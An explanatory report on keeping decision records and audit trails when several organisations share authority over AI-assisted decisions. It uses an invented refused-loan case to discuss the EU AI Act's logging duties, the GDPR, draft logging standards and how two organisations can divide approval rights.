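# Shared authority and audit trails for AI-assisted decisions across organisations

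## What a decision record must show when several organisations are involved

Banks, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to recommend decisions, which a member of staff then accepts or rejects. Whoever makes such a decision may later need records to explain it to the person it affects, an auditor, a regulator or a court. If one organisation owns the data and the software and employs the staff, it holds all of those records, though they may be untidy. Explaining a decision is harder when one organisation's staff accept a recommendation from a second organisation's AI system, which used data from a third, because the evidence is spread across all three and usually none of them holds all of it.

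*Authority* is the right, given by law, contract or office, to approve, refuse or override a decision. Organisations have *shared authority* when each holds part of the authority over one decision. An *approval* is the recorded acceptance of a recommendation by a named person or a stated rule. A *permission* is what a computer system lets a person or another system read or do at a given time. A person can easily have permission without authority, or authority without permission. For example, a bank clerk may be able to open a loan file but have no authority to refuse the loan, while a director may have that authority but no login.

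### A refused loan

In an invented example, a sole trader applies for a loan of €300,000, which a bank and a public guarantee agency must jointly grant or refuse. The bank's officer uses a vendor's AI assistant, which runs on another company's model. A credit bureau supplies the applicant's credit score, for which the threshold is 600. Five organisations are involved, and the applicant has probably heard of only three.

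| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:58 | The applicant lets the bank's assistant read account data until 10:30 |
| 10:02 | The credit bureau returns a score of 540 |
| 10:05:10 | The assistant recommends refusal |
| 10:06:00 | The bank's officer approves the recommendation |
| 13:10 | The bureau corrects the score to 610 |
| 14:30 | The agency's officer confirms the refusal from a summary showing 540 |
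| Eight months later | The applicant objects |

In this timeline, "approves" means that the bank's officer accepted the assistant's recommendation to refuse the applicant, 50 seconds after the assistant made it. The bureau's correction raised the score to ten points above the threshold. Eighty minutes after the correction, the agency's officer confirmed the refusal with the old score in view. The timeline does not show whether the bureau notified the bank or the agency of the correction, which is much of what the applicant will want to know.

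### Why the bank cannot answer from its own files

If the bank has to reply to the objection, its staff can probably find the officer's approval and the text of the recommendation. The bank's own systems are much less likely to show which version of the model produced that text, what happened inside the bureau between 10:02 and 13:10, or what the agency's officer had on screen at 14:30. These gaps can occur even if nobody was careless, because organisations now build software from services that other organisations run.

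*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes an algorithmic supply chain as a group of organisations that each contribute to producing, deploying or using an AI system, with data flowing between them. For example, one company's sensor system might feed a second company's analytics system, which feeds a third company's decision-making system. The loan decision involves a similar chain. The bureau sends a score to the assistant, the assistant sends data to the model and gets text back, the bank's officer reads the text, and a summary reaches the agency. Data, a model, software and two people together produced the refusal, and no one organisation controlled them all.

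Cobbe and colleagues use "accountability" to mean an arrangement in which someone gives an account of their conduct to a forum, such as a regulator, which weighs the account and may impose consequences. The bank is an obvious party to give that account for the loan, but it cannot see along the chain past what they call the accountability horizon. An organisation generally knows whom it deals with directly and may know whom those parties deal with, but it may know nothing about anyone further along. Knowing who is involved is not enough either, because organisations that deploy an AI system typically have no access to the model and often have little information about how its maker trained and tested it. The company behind the model also has a limited view of the chain and may not know that anyone uses the model on loan applications.

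*Position is Power* (2025) describes how each organisation in a chain built on a large language model can add to the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape the model's answers, but can see only its own additions. If the vendor had instructed the assistant to recommend refusal whenever a score falls below the threshold, the bank's staff would not find that instruction in their own settings.

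According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), suppliers do not pass what they know about risks down the chain, most likely for commercial confidentiality. A supplier may also be unaware that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when technologies from different suppliers are combined. The loan looks most like the last case. The bureau corrected its score the same day, and the agency's officer read the available summary. Both may have followed their own procedures, and any failure would have arisen between the two organisations.

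Cobbe and colleagues also point out that data can take a different route through the chain each time. A list of suppliers in the bank's procurement files therefore does not establish who took part at 10:05 that morning. They add that an organisation that does not know who will later ask it for an account may not know what information to keep, or in what form. At 10:02 the bureau had no particular reason to expect a dispute over this score. It is hard to say how often real decisions involve as many organisations as the trader's loan, because *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes empirical documentation of who supplies whom as still relatively underdeveloped.

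### Logs, audit trails and decision records

Nearly every computer system writes some kind of log, but that log rarely contains all the evidence a decision record needs. Software writes system logs for the people who run it, and they list technical events such as a request arriving, a response leaving or a process failing. An engineer might establish from the vendor's log that the assistant returned a response at 10:05:10 and how long it took. The log will rarely show whether the person who clicked "accept" 50 seconds later had the authority to refuse a loan of €300,000, because engineers do not need that information.

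An audit trail is a time-ordered record of events and approvals that an organisation keeps so that someone who was not there, and has no reason to take the organisation's word, can check later what happened. It therefore has to include human approvals as well as machine events, and it should be *tamper-evident*, meaning that a later change or deletion leaves a detectable mark.

A decision record is everything the participants keep about one decision: the recommendation, its inputs, the permissions in force, the approvals and the outcome. The decision record for the trader's loan covers one application across five organisations, unlike the bank's audit trail, which might cover thousands of applications but only one organisation. The record need not be kept in one place, and for this loan it almost certainly is not.

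| Record | What it holds | What a reader could establish about the loan |
|---|---|---|
| System log | Technical events in one system | The assistant returned a response at 10:05:10 |
| Audit trail | Events and approvals, in order, usually within one organisation | The bank's officer approved the recommendation at 10:06:00, and on what authority |
| Decision record | Inputs, recommendation, permissions, approvals and outcome of one decision, wherever they are | The agency's officer confirmed the refusal at 14:30 from a score that the bureau had corrected at 13:10 |

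The bottom right-hand cell matters most to the applicant. No single organisation's trail can fill it, because the correction is in the bureau's records and the confirmation is in the agency's.

Someone decides beforehand what goes into each of these records. *Accountability Capture* (2025) draws on a survey of organisations that use algorithmic systems for purposes such as hiring and purchasing. It describes a stage of analysis in which an organisation might review how a system works and then which aspects of it staff can document. Anything left out at that stage will be missing from the record when someone raises an objection.

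Even a full record cannot settle whether an action was justified, and the standards tend to blur this limit. Under a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) design principle, it should be possible to trace security-relevant actions to the entity on whose behalf they are taken. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) reads definitions of this kind as already reaching towards justification, but finds nothing in the traced record that settles the question. In the loan case, complete records might show that both officers acted within their authority on a score of 540, and a reader would still have to argue about whether refusing was right.

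### From "many hands" to supply chains

When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. This "many hands" problem is older than present-day AI. Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that it takes a particular form with computer systems, because groups or organisations usually build them, sometimes with components that others developed.

Kroll (2021), in *Outlining Traceability*, tried to turn accountability from a widely shared goal into something an engineer could work towards. For Kroll, traceability requires establishing how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose. Records of what the system did mechanically have to connect with the human decisions behind it. In the loan case, the record might show that the assistant compared 540 with 600. But somebody chose 600, presumably for a reason, and an investigator should be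 able to trace the comparison back to that choice. Kroll drew his requirements from AI principles and policy documents around the world, compared them with the tools available to practitioners, and found gaps.

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) widened the scope of review by treating automated decision-making as a process with both human and technical elements. The process begins when someone conceives of the system and continues through its use and consequences to any later investigation. On this view, the officer's 50 seconds are as much a part of the decision as the model's output, so a reviewer who has only the output does not have the whole decision.

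Two years later Cobbe, now writing with Veale and Singh, counted that framework among the work that takes the perspective of a single organisation. They argue that tools for documenting one stage of a system's life are of limited help when the missing information is about the connections between organisations. They mention some ways to see further along the chain of organisations. Organisations could track data as they flow from one party to the next, the law could require information about who works with whom, and AI providers could check their customers' purposes as banks check theirs, though such checks reach only a step or two along the chain. Their diagnosis is persuasive, but they say they offer no concrete technical or organisational proposals, so a bank could not build a record from the paper.

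### Approvals as events

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, do propose something to build. In one of their motivating scenarios, which is close to the loan example, a retail bank deploys a chatbot for mortgage questions, a customer follows its advice, and underwriting later finds the recommended product unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was serving customers at the time, which prompt templates were active, who approved the deployment and who authorised any emergency fixes. They write that in many current deployments this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

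The central idea is to record human decisions as events with the same standing as technical ones. An *approval* event records the authorisation of a dataset, a model version or a wider rollout. A *risk waiver* records a departure from a standard control, limited to a stated time or scope. An *attestation* is a statement about a matter such as licensing or the completeness of an evaluation. Each event records who owns the decision, a rationale or statement, the identifiers of whatever the decision covers, any constraints, and references to supporting documents such as a risk assessment. An auditor can then check whether a change to the system came before or after the approval meant to permit it.

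The design has three layers. In the *capture* layer, small pieces of code called emitters sit inside existing tools and send out an event whenever something relevant happens, such as the end of a training run or a change of prompt template, and people enter their approvals at set checkpoints. The *store* layer keeps the events in a log that systems can add to but can't rewrite unnoticed, because each entry carries a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents and the entry before it. Organisations that can't share raw logs can instead publish signed pointers, which are digitally signed references to records held elsewhere. In the *use* layer, auditors verify that the log is intact, filter it to rebuild a timeline for one model or deployment, and export the part they need. The system can also log each export to record who looked at the evidence.

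All events share a small set of core fields. Filling them in for the bank officer's approval at 10:06:00 gives an idea of how well they suit a single decision.

| Core field | Content | For the approval at 10:06:00 |
|---|---|---|
| `event_id`, `timestamp` | Which event, and when | A unique identifier; the date and time |
| `system`, `actor` | Where it happened and who acted | The bank's loan system; the officer |
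| `event_type` | Kind of event | Approval |
| `model_id`, `deployment_id` | Model version and the installation in which it runs | The model behind the assistant; the bank's installation |
| `dataset_id` | Dataset version | No obvious entry: a credit score is not a dataset |
| `details` | Free-form content | The application, the recommendation, the officer's reason |
| `prev_hash`, `curr_hash` | Fingerprints of the previous and current entries | Computed by the software |
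| `sig` (optional) | Digital signature | The bank's |

The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues describe fits this case only partly. It follows a model from training data through selection and adaptation to deployment and monitoring, and its approvals are mostly of datasets and releases, rather than an officer's acceptance of a recommendation about one applicant. They ask that the trail link outputs to decision points wherever outputs influence later actions, but the core has no field for an individual decision or for the permission under which the assistant read the applicant's account data. Both could go into `details`, where they would be easy to leave out. A better place is probably a profile, their term for a sector-specific extension that adds required fields and rules. Their example is a high-risk profile that requires an approval before any deployment. A profile for jointly decided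 loans could require an application number on every event, and approval from both the bank and the agency before anyone records an outcome.

### What the prototype tested

Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small open-source Python library, `llm-audit-trail`. Developers attach it to common tools for training and serving models. Risk and compliance staff enter approvals, waivers and attestations through a command-line program, which prompts them for an owner and a rationale. All entries go into one file. A verification function recomputes their fingerprints in order and reports the first entry that does not match.

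This makes it credible that one organisation could keep technical events and human approvals in a single checkable sequence. The paper calls the integration effort modest but does not measure it. It describes the library as deliberately less than a full governance platform and leaves confidentiality out of scope. At the end, it returns to the mortgage chatbot and sketches what investigators could look up, but nobody carried out an investigation with the tool.

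For the loan, the larger gap is that the prototype keeps a single log. Ojewale and colleagues argue that an audit trail should work across organisational boundaries, because no organisation controls the whole life of a model. But they report no trial in which several organisations wrote or joined records, and no study of auditors or officers using the tool. They leave coordination between many writers, and research on how auditors engage with such data, to future work. The bank could perhaps have used something like this library for its own part of the morning, but the correction at 13:10 would still have been in the bureau's files.

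### Questions about the trader's loan

Whoever handles the objection eight months later will need answers to at least the following questions, most of which will require asking more than one organisation.

- What did the law require each of the five organisations to record, and for how long?
- Who had the authority to refuse the loan, and did the refusal take effect at 10:06:00 or only when the agency confirmed it at 14:30?
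- What did each officer have in view when approving, and did either of them review it?
- Which score and which account data went into the recommendation, and which model version, with whose instructions, produced it?
- What could the assistant read between 09:58 and 10:30, who had given it that permission, and did it read anything afterwards?
- Whom did the bureau tell about the correction, and when did the bank and the agency learn of it?
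- How can an investigator establish that entries in five separate sets of records concern the same application?
- Has anyone changed or deleted an entry since, and who is entitled to read the entries that remain?
- Could an outsider with nothing but the records put these events in the right order, and is there any evidence, beyond the order itself, that the score of 540 was the reason for the refusal?

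## Finding out what the law requires each organisation to record

EU law requires companies to record much more about how certain AI systems run than about the people who accept their recommendations. For the trader's loan, the recording duties come mainly from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which regulates AI systems much like other products. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds duties about personal data, whether or not AI is used.

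### Which duties apply, and from when

Most of the AI Act's duties fall on providers and deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority. In the loan case, the vendor is the assistant's provider and the bank is its deployer.

The relevant duties apply only to *high-risk* systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses that make a system high-risk, including evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons. A sole trader is a natural person, so the assistant is probably high-risk, though it might not be if the applicant were a limited company. The Act exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence decisions, but never one that profiles people, so the vendor could hardly rely on the exemption.

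The guarantee agency's position is less clear. Its officer read a summary at 14:30, but if the agency never used the assistant itself, it is hard to call the agency a deployer. If it isn't one, it has no recording duties under the AI Act, even though it shares the decision with the bank.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them.

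| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under EU product-safety law, such as medical devices, and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses whose duties now start in December 2027. Some vendors' compliance pages still give August 2026, which is now wrong for these duties. The Omnibus changed the dates and the article on supplier contracts, but did not change the wording on logging, human oversight, log retention and explanations.

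It also kept a grace period for older systems. If the vendor puts the assistant into service before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. According to a recital, the date of the first unit counts, so the vendor could keep selling an unchanged design to new banks. The amended text does not settle whether moving the assistant to a new version of the underlying model is a significant change. If it is not, the duties may never apply to the assistant. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

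### What the system must log

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, ties the logs to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider to monitor the system after it goes on the market
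- helping the deployer to monitor the system in operation.

All three purposes concern the system's behaviour, and none is to explain an individual decision to the person it affects. A log of errors, version changes and unusual inputs could arguably satisfy Article 12 without showing that anyone accepted a recommendation at 10:06:00.

The Act sets more specific logging requirements for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by comparing it with a database. The log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Under Article 14(5), at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person rule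 for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

The Act has no equivalent list for credit decisions. The vendor must design the assistant so that a person can oversee it and disregard its output, and under Article 26(2) the bank must assign that oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. But these articles don't expressly require the bank to record who oversaw a particular decision or what they did. The Act would have required the names of the two officers who approved the trader's refusal only if they had been checking a facial recognition match.

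### How long to keep the logs

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Data protection law in particular can require them to erase logs earlier.

The trader objected after eight months. An organisation that kept its logs for only the six-month minimum could have deleted them two months earlier. It would then have to defend six months as an appropriate period for a system that helps to refuse loans, which seems difficult if applicants can still complain or sue after that. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must also keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law requires, so the bank needs to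 look up the retention period for that documentation and not assume that six months is enough.

Both articles cover only logs under the organisation's control. If the assistant runs on the vendor's servers and the bank's officers use it through a browser, the bank may control very few of the logs. Neither article requires the model company to keep logs unless it also provides or deploys a high-risk system. The vendor's logs may therefore hold the only surviving record of the request that reached the model at about 10:05 and the text the model returned.

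By contrast, Article 18 of the Act requires the provider to keep technical documentation about the system's design available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Eight years after the refusal, an investigator might still be able to read how the vendor designed the assistant but find no record of what it did that morning.

### What supplier contracts must cover

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus wording names AI models explicitly, so the vendor needs such an agreement with the model company. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, except those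 supplying general-purpose AI models. The European Union also made breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The agreement is for the provider's benefit, and the bank is not a party to it. Article 25(4) does not oblige the vendor to promise the bank a copy of the log for 10:05:10, or the bureau to tell the agency about a corrected score. The bank has to negotiate for those records separately.

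The bank could also become a provider itself. If it turned the vendor's general office assistant into a credit-assessment system, Article 25(1) would make the bank the provider of that high-risk system. The amended Article 25(2) would then require the vendor to help, where relevant by handing over technical documentation, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving technical access for testing. The vendor would not have this duty if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The bank's procurement staff should check for such a statement before anyone enters a loan application into a general-purpose tool.

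### Two draft standards for logging

Article 12 does not specify what a log entry should contain. Standards bodies are drafting two documents to supply that detail: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard that adapts logging to the AI Act.

*Artificial intelligence* (2025), from the European standards committee CEN, contains the version of ISO/IEC 24970 that national bodies voted on until February 2026. Its first four clauses cover scope, references, definitions and abbreviations. The table sets out the remaining clauses. Its details of clauses 8 and 9 come from *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE.

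| Clause | Main content of the 2025 draft | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Logging and use of logs | Logs can include inputs, outputs, decisions, errors and notes. Logging must let a reader trace links between events where managing risk requires it and it is technically feasible. | "User override" is one of the draft's examples of an event. Acceptance is not. |
| 6. Design | Risk determines which events to detect and log. Timestamps must be accurate enough for the type of event, and a reader should be able to establish the time zone. | The vendor has to decide how exact 10:05:10 needs to be. |
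| 7. Triggers | Entries can follow from operation (a user's request and its outcome, an error, an outlying input), from automated monitoring (bias, drift) or from human oversight. | The request and the recommendation fit the first group. |
| 8. Information to log | Error details, how the system handled the error, times, component identifiers, and user IDs where privacy permits. | The officer's user ID might appear. |
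| 9. Storage and access | Long-term storage only for logs that law or regulation requires. Rules determine who can read, write or delete. Third parties need permission and must be able to protect the logs and delete them later. | The agency would need permission to read the vendor's log. |
| Annex A | An optional example of a data structure. | The vendor could adapt it. |

Clause 7 leaves some doubt about whether an approval triggers a log entry. VDE summarises its human-oversight triggers as interventions by users or operators, and an officer who clicks "accept" after 50 seconds has arguably not intervened. So although an override would leave an entry, the bank might have no entry for the approval it has to explain.

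Clause 5 also has a requirement that the bank could use when buying a system. The technical documentation must, as applicable, explain and justify the criteria for logging an event, the accuracy of timestamps and any limits due to storage or privacy, and specify what the system does if the log's memory overloads. A buyer who reads it will know in advance what they cannot find out from the log.

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1, lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, so some or all of the international text becomes part of its own requirements. It then adds requirements needed for the Act. The provider must determine a suitable level of traceability based on the harm the system could cause. If that harm is irreversible, for example, the logs must be kept until the harm can be identified and attributed. The draft also contains separate rules for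 biometric identification and an annex that maps its clauses to the Act. Adam Leon Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes this as a deliberate division of labour in which the international body writes the technical specification and the European one connects it to the law, under a cooperation agreement dating from 1991.

The European draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how a system was functioning from its automatic logs. The reconstruction must be detailed enough for an authority or the provider to check whether the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The vendor could meet this definition perfectly for the trader's loan, because the assistant was the approved version and was assessing credit as intended, using a score of 540. The definition does not cover the agency's confirmation at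 14:30.

Human oversight has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. The German standards body opened a project for it in May 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). An older Serbian catalogue entry, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229:2025* (2025), still describes Part 1 as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. Anyone relying on that description might expect the logging standard to cover approvals, and should also read Part 3.

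In June 2026 Smith reported that both standards were still drafts, with ISO/IEC 24970 at the final-draft stage and the European standard, prEN 18229-1, at the public-enquiry stage. CEN forecasts that the European standard will be published on 30 May 2027 and the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 two weeks later, which would leave providers of credit systems about six months to prepare. Following a published standard is voluntary, but if the EU's Official Journal cites the European standard, a provider that follows it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

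### Who must explain the refusal

The vendor has most of the logging duties, but the trader will probably write to the bank for an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act covers most Annex III systems and gives a right to an explanation to people affected by a deployer's decision that relies on such a system's output. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. To answer, the bank would need to know what its officer did with the recommendation, but Article 86 does not expressly require it to have recorded that.

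The starting date of this right is debatable. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, so on its face the article has applied since 2 August 2026. But the Omnibus did postpone the rule that classifies credit systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that there are no high-risk systems for the right to apply to until December 2027. The article also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and for credit scores the GDPR often does.

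The leading case on credit scores concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a negative assessment of her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weight it gave each factor, calling this a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled (C-634/21) that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when the recipient "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into, perform or end a contract.

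The Court was concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender counted as making the decision. The bureau would not have to explain an automated decision to the applicant, and the lender generally could not, because it did not know how the bureau had calculated the score. Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, and people subject to them can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

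In the trader's case, the legally relevant decision might therefore have occurred at 10:02, before the assistant recommended anything. That depends on how heavily the bank relies on scores, and the record of a single loan is poor evidence of that. In the SCHUFA case, the German court had found that an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases. The bank would therefore need figures across many applications, such as how often its officers approve loans for people who score below 600. The ruling also doesn't settle how to treat a case where an AI assistant and two human approvals come between the score and the refusal. The bank will presumably argue that its officer made the decision, while the trader will cite the 50 seconds it took.

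The Court ruled on what an explanation must contain in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. It could be enough to explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough.

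The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. If it believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot contain a general rule that denies access whenever trade secrets are at stake.

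Neither ruling sets a retention period, but together they make it risky for the bureau to keep too few records. To explain why the score was 540, the bureau needs the data and scoring method as they stood at 10:02. If the correction at 13:10 overwrote them, the bureau can explain only the corrected score of 610, which the trader has no reason to dispute.

### Joint control and the corrected score

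Organisations that jointly determine the purposes and means of processing personal data are *joint controllers*. Article 26 of the GDPR requires them to agree on who is responsible for each obligation under the regulation, especially informing people and answering their requests, unless the law already divides those responsibilities. They must make the essence of the arrangement available to the people whose data they process. Regardless of the arrangement, those people can exercise their rights against each joint controller.

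The bank and the agency are probably joint controllers for assessing the application, since they decide it together. The trader could then send a request for data to either of them, even if their agreement assigns those requests to the bank. The bureau is more likely a separate controller for its scoring, while the vendor may be a *processor*, which handles data on the bank's instructions under a contract. These roles depend on what each organisation does, so the five should settle them before the first loan. Article 26 requires joint controllers to divide their responsibilities, but not to keep a joint record of each decision.

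Article 19 of the GDPR also requires a controller that rectifies personal data at someone's request to inform each recipient it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the trader had asked for the correction, the bureau had to inform the bank, but not necessarily the agency, which seems to have received the score from someone else. It is less clear whether the rule applies to an error that the bureau found itself. The rule also sets no deadline in hours, so a notice the following morning could have been lawful and still have arrived after the agency's confirmation.

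### Canada's approach

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers, counts AI systems among the models that a financial institution has to manage under Guideline E-23 on model risk management. OSFI issued the final guideline in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. OSFI expects an institution to keep an inventory of its models, rate their risk, and document and review them from design to retirement. Someone must be responsible for approving a model for use, and the guideline also covers models bought from vendors.

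Under E-23, the bank's files ought to show who approved the assistant for credit decisions, on what evidence and with what known limitations. The AI Act largely leaves this information with the vendor. E-23 would help less with events at 10:06:00, because it concerns approval of the model, not the officer's approval of a recommendation. Because E-23 is a supervisor's guideline, it gives the applicant no right to an explanation, and it would not bind the vendor, the model company or, in most cases, the bureau.

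### Duties in the loan case

The table below assumes that the loan dates from after 2 December 2027 and that the grace period does not cover the assistant. The last column lists gaps in the EU rules above. Sector rules or national administrative law may fill some of them, and the organisations can fill the rest by contract.

| Organisation | Probable role | What it must record, keep or supply | What the EU rules above do not expressly require it to record |
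|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Deployer; joint controller with the agency | Logs under its control, for at least six months or as financial services law requires; an explanation of the assistant's role and the main elements of the decision; an arrangement with the agency | Which officer accepted the recommendation, when and why |
| Vendor | Provider; processor for the bank | Automatic logging; logs under its control for at least six months; technical documentation for ten years; a written agreement with the model company | What the bank's officer did with the recommendation |
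| Model company | Supplier of a general-purpose model | A written agreement with the vendor; documentation for businesses that build on the model | The request and answer at about 10:05 |
| Credit bureau | Controller; perhaps also provider and deployer of its own scoring system | An explanation of the 540, if the score counts as an automated decision; notice of a rectification to recipients | The old score and its inputs, once it has corrected them |
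| Guarantee agency | Joint controller with the bank; perhaps not a deployer | An arrangement with the bank; answers to the trader's data requests | What its officer had on screen at 14:30 |

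## Dividing the authority to approve between organisations

The EU rules on recording don't settle whether the bank refused the trader's loan at 10:06:00 or only told the agency its preference. That depends on how the two organisations divided the authority to decide. They should agree on this before anyone builds the software, because otherwise a developer will decide it for them by choosing whose screen gets the "refuse" button.

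The agreement has to assign at least five rights.

| Right | What the holder may do | Possible holder for the trader's loan |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend | Propose an outcome without bringing it about | The vendor's assistant |
| Approve | Accept the recommendation on behalf of an organisation | One officer at the bank and one at the agency |
| Refuse | Turn the application down | The bank and the agency together |
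| Override | Replace an officer's decision with a different one | A senior officer in the same organisation |
| Stop | Halt the process without deciding the application | Either organisation |

The agreement can avoid phrases such as "approved the refusal" by saying that officers accept or reject a *recommendation* and organisations grant or refuse a *loan*. Anyone who notices that the assistant is reading the wrong applicant's account should be able to stop it at once, even if they have no authority over loans.

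### Separation of duties

Splitting a task between people is an old precaution against fraud. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson argued that military computer security mainly protects secrets, while businesses mainly need to stop people from falsifying records. One of their main safeguards was *separation of duty*, giving the parts of an operation to different people. When a company buys something, for example, one person authorises the order, another records the delivery, another records the invoice, and another authorises payment. An employee then needs colleagues' help to get the company to pay for goods that never arrived.

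Clark and Wilson also barred anyone who certifies a program from running it on live data. In the loan case, whoever chose the threshold of 600 or wrote the assistant's instructions should not also approve applications.

A fixed list of roles is not enough if two officers can each give either the first or the second approval. The software must also record who has acted on each application, so that nobody gives both approvals. This is called *dynamic* separation of duty. Nash and Poland gave a commercial example that mechanisms built to the US government's security criteria of the time could not enforce by themselves. They also found that a widely used product for protecting financial transactions enforced a sensible policy with separation of duty, but met neither those criteria nor Clark and Wilson's rules. A bank buying approval software should therefore test the exact rule it needs rather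 than rely on a certificate of general conformity.

When organisations divide the authority to approve, their software may not show who has already acted. If an officer on secondment from the bank to the agency kept both logins, she could approve the same application twice, and neither system would detect it.

### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | Speed | Protection against error | Clarity of blame |
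|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | One person's working time | Only as good as that person's attention | Clear, if the approver had the evidence |
| Approval in sequence | Slow, because each approver waits for the one before | Good if later approvers look afresh, poor if they defer | Blurred, because each can point to another |
| Joint approval by a set number of parties | As slow as the last approver needed, though they can work in parallel | Depends on how many must agree | Clear, if the record shows each party's decision |
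| Approval with a veto | One approver's time plus a period for objections | Extra protection only if the veto holder looks | Clear after a veto, unclear after silence |
| Approval by rule below a limit | Immediate | Consistent, but any mistake in the rule affects every case | Falls on whoever set the rule |

Both the bank and the agency had to approve the trader's loan, and their officers did so one after the other. The agency's confirmation came 4 hours and 24 minutes after the bank's approval. If both officers had received the application at 10:05:10, they could have finished sooner, and neither would have known the other's view.

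Joint approval also needs a rule about which outcome requires agreement. Suppose each officer, judging independently, would wrongly refuse 10 of every 100 creditworthy applicants. If both officers must agree to grant a loan, and either can refuse it alone, they will refuse 19 of the 100. If both must agree to refuse a loan, and either can grant it alone, they will refuse only 1, but they will also grant more loans to people who can't repay. The bank and the agency must agree on either outcome, so they would grant 81 loans, refuse 1 and disagree about 18. They need to agree in advance on a procedure for deciding those 18.

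A veto suits a party with a narrow interest, such as a fraud team that needs to see every application but rarely objects. Its weakness is that when the veto holder is silent, they might have consented, been absent or not read the message. The bank and the agency could reduce this doubt by requiring the veto holder to confirm that someone had looked at each application, but that would bring back most of the delay of joint approval.

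Approval by rule works for small, frequent decisions. The agency might guarantee any loan below €25,000 to an applicant who scores above 650, which leaves its officers more time for loans like the trader's. Staff or applicants may split a larger loan to stay below the limit, so the limit should apply to the total one applicant borrows over a year. Because nobody reviews each case, such an approval may count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

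### What a second approver adds

Suppose a reviewer misses 30% of wrong recommendations. If a second reviewer also misses 30%, and the two make their mistakes independently, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. But a second reviewer who sees that a colleague has already approved may simply agree. If that happens half the time, the share that gets past both is

$$0.3 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.3) = 0.195$$

or 19.5%. The 0.5 inside the brackets covers the cases where the second reviewer defers and catches nothing. The rest covers the cases where the second reviewer checks but still misses 30%.

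| How often the second reviewer defers | Wrong recommendations that pass, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Never | 90 |
| A quarter of the time | about 143 |
| Half the time | 195 |
| Three-quarters of the time | about 248 |
| Always | 300 |

Protection falls linearly as deference increases, and a second reviewer who always defers adds only delay. These figures are illustrative and assume that the first officer's 30% already allows for deference to the assistant.

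Two careful reviewers can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same data. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 wrong recommendations rest on an outdated score that looks correct to both officers, so neither can catch them. If each officer misses 300 in total, each misses 200 of the other 900, or about 22%. Working independently, they both miss about 44 of the 900, so 144 wrong recommendations pass, compared with 90 if all their misses were independent. The trader's case looks like one of the 100, since both officers relied on a score of 540. Fetching the score again would have helped more than adding a third officer to read the same summary.

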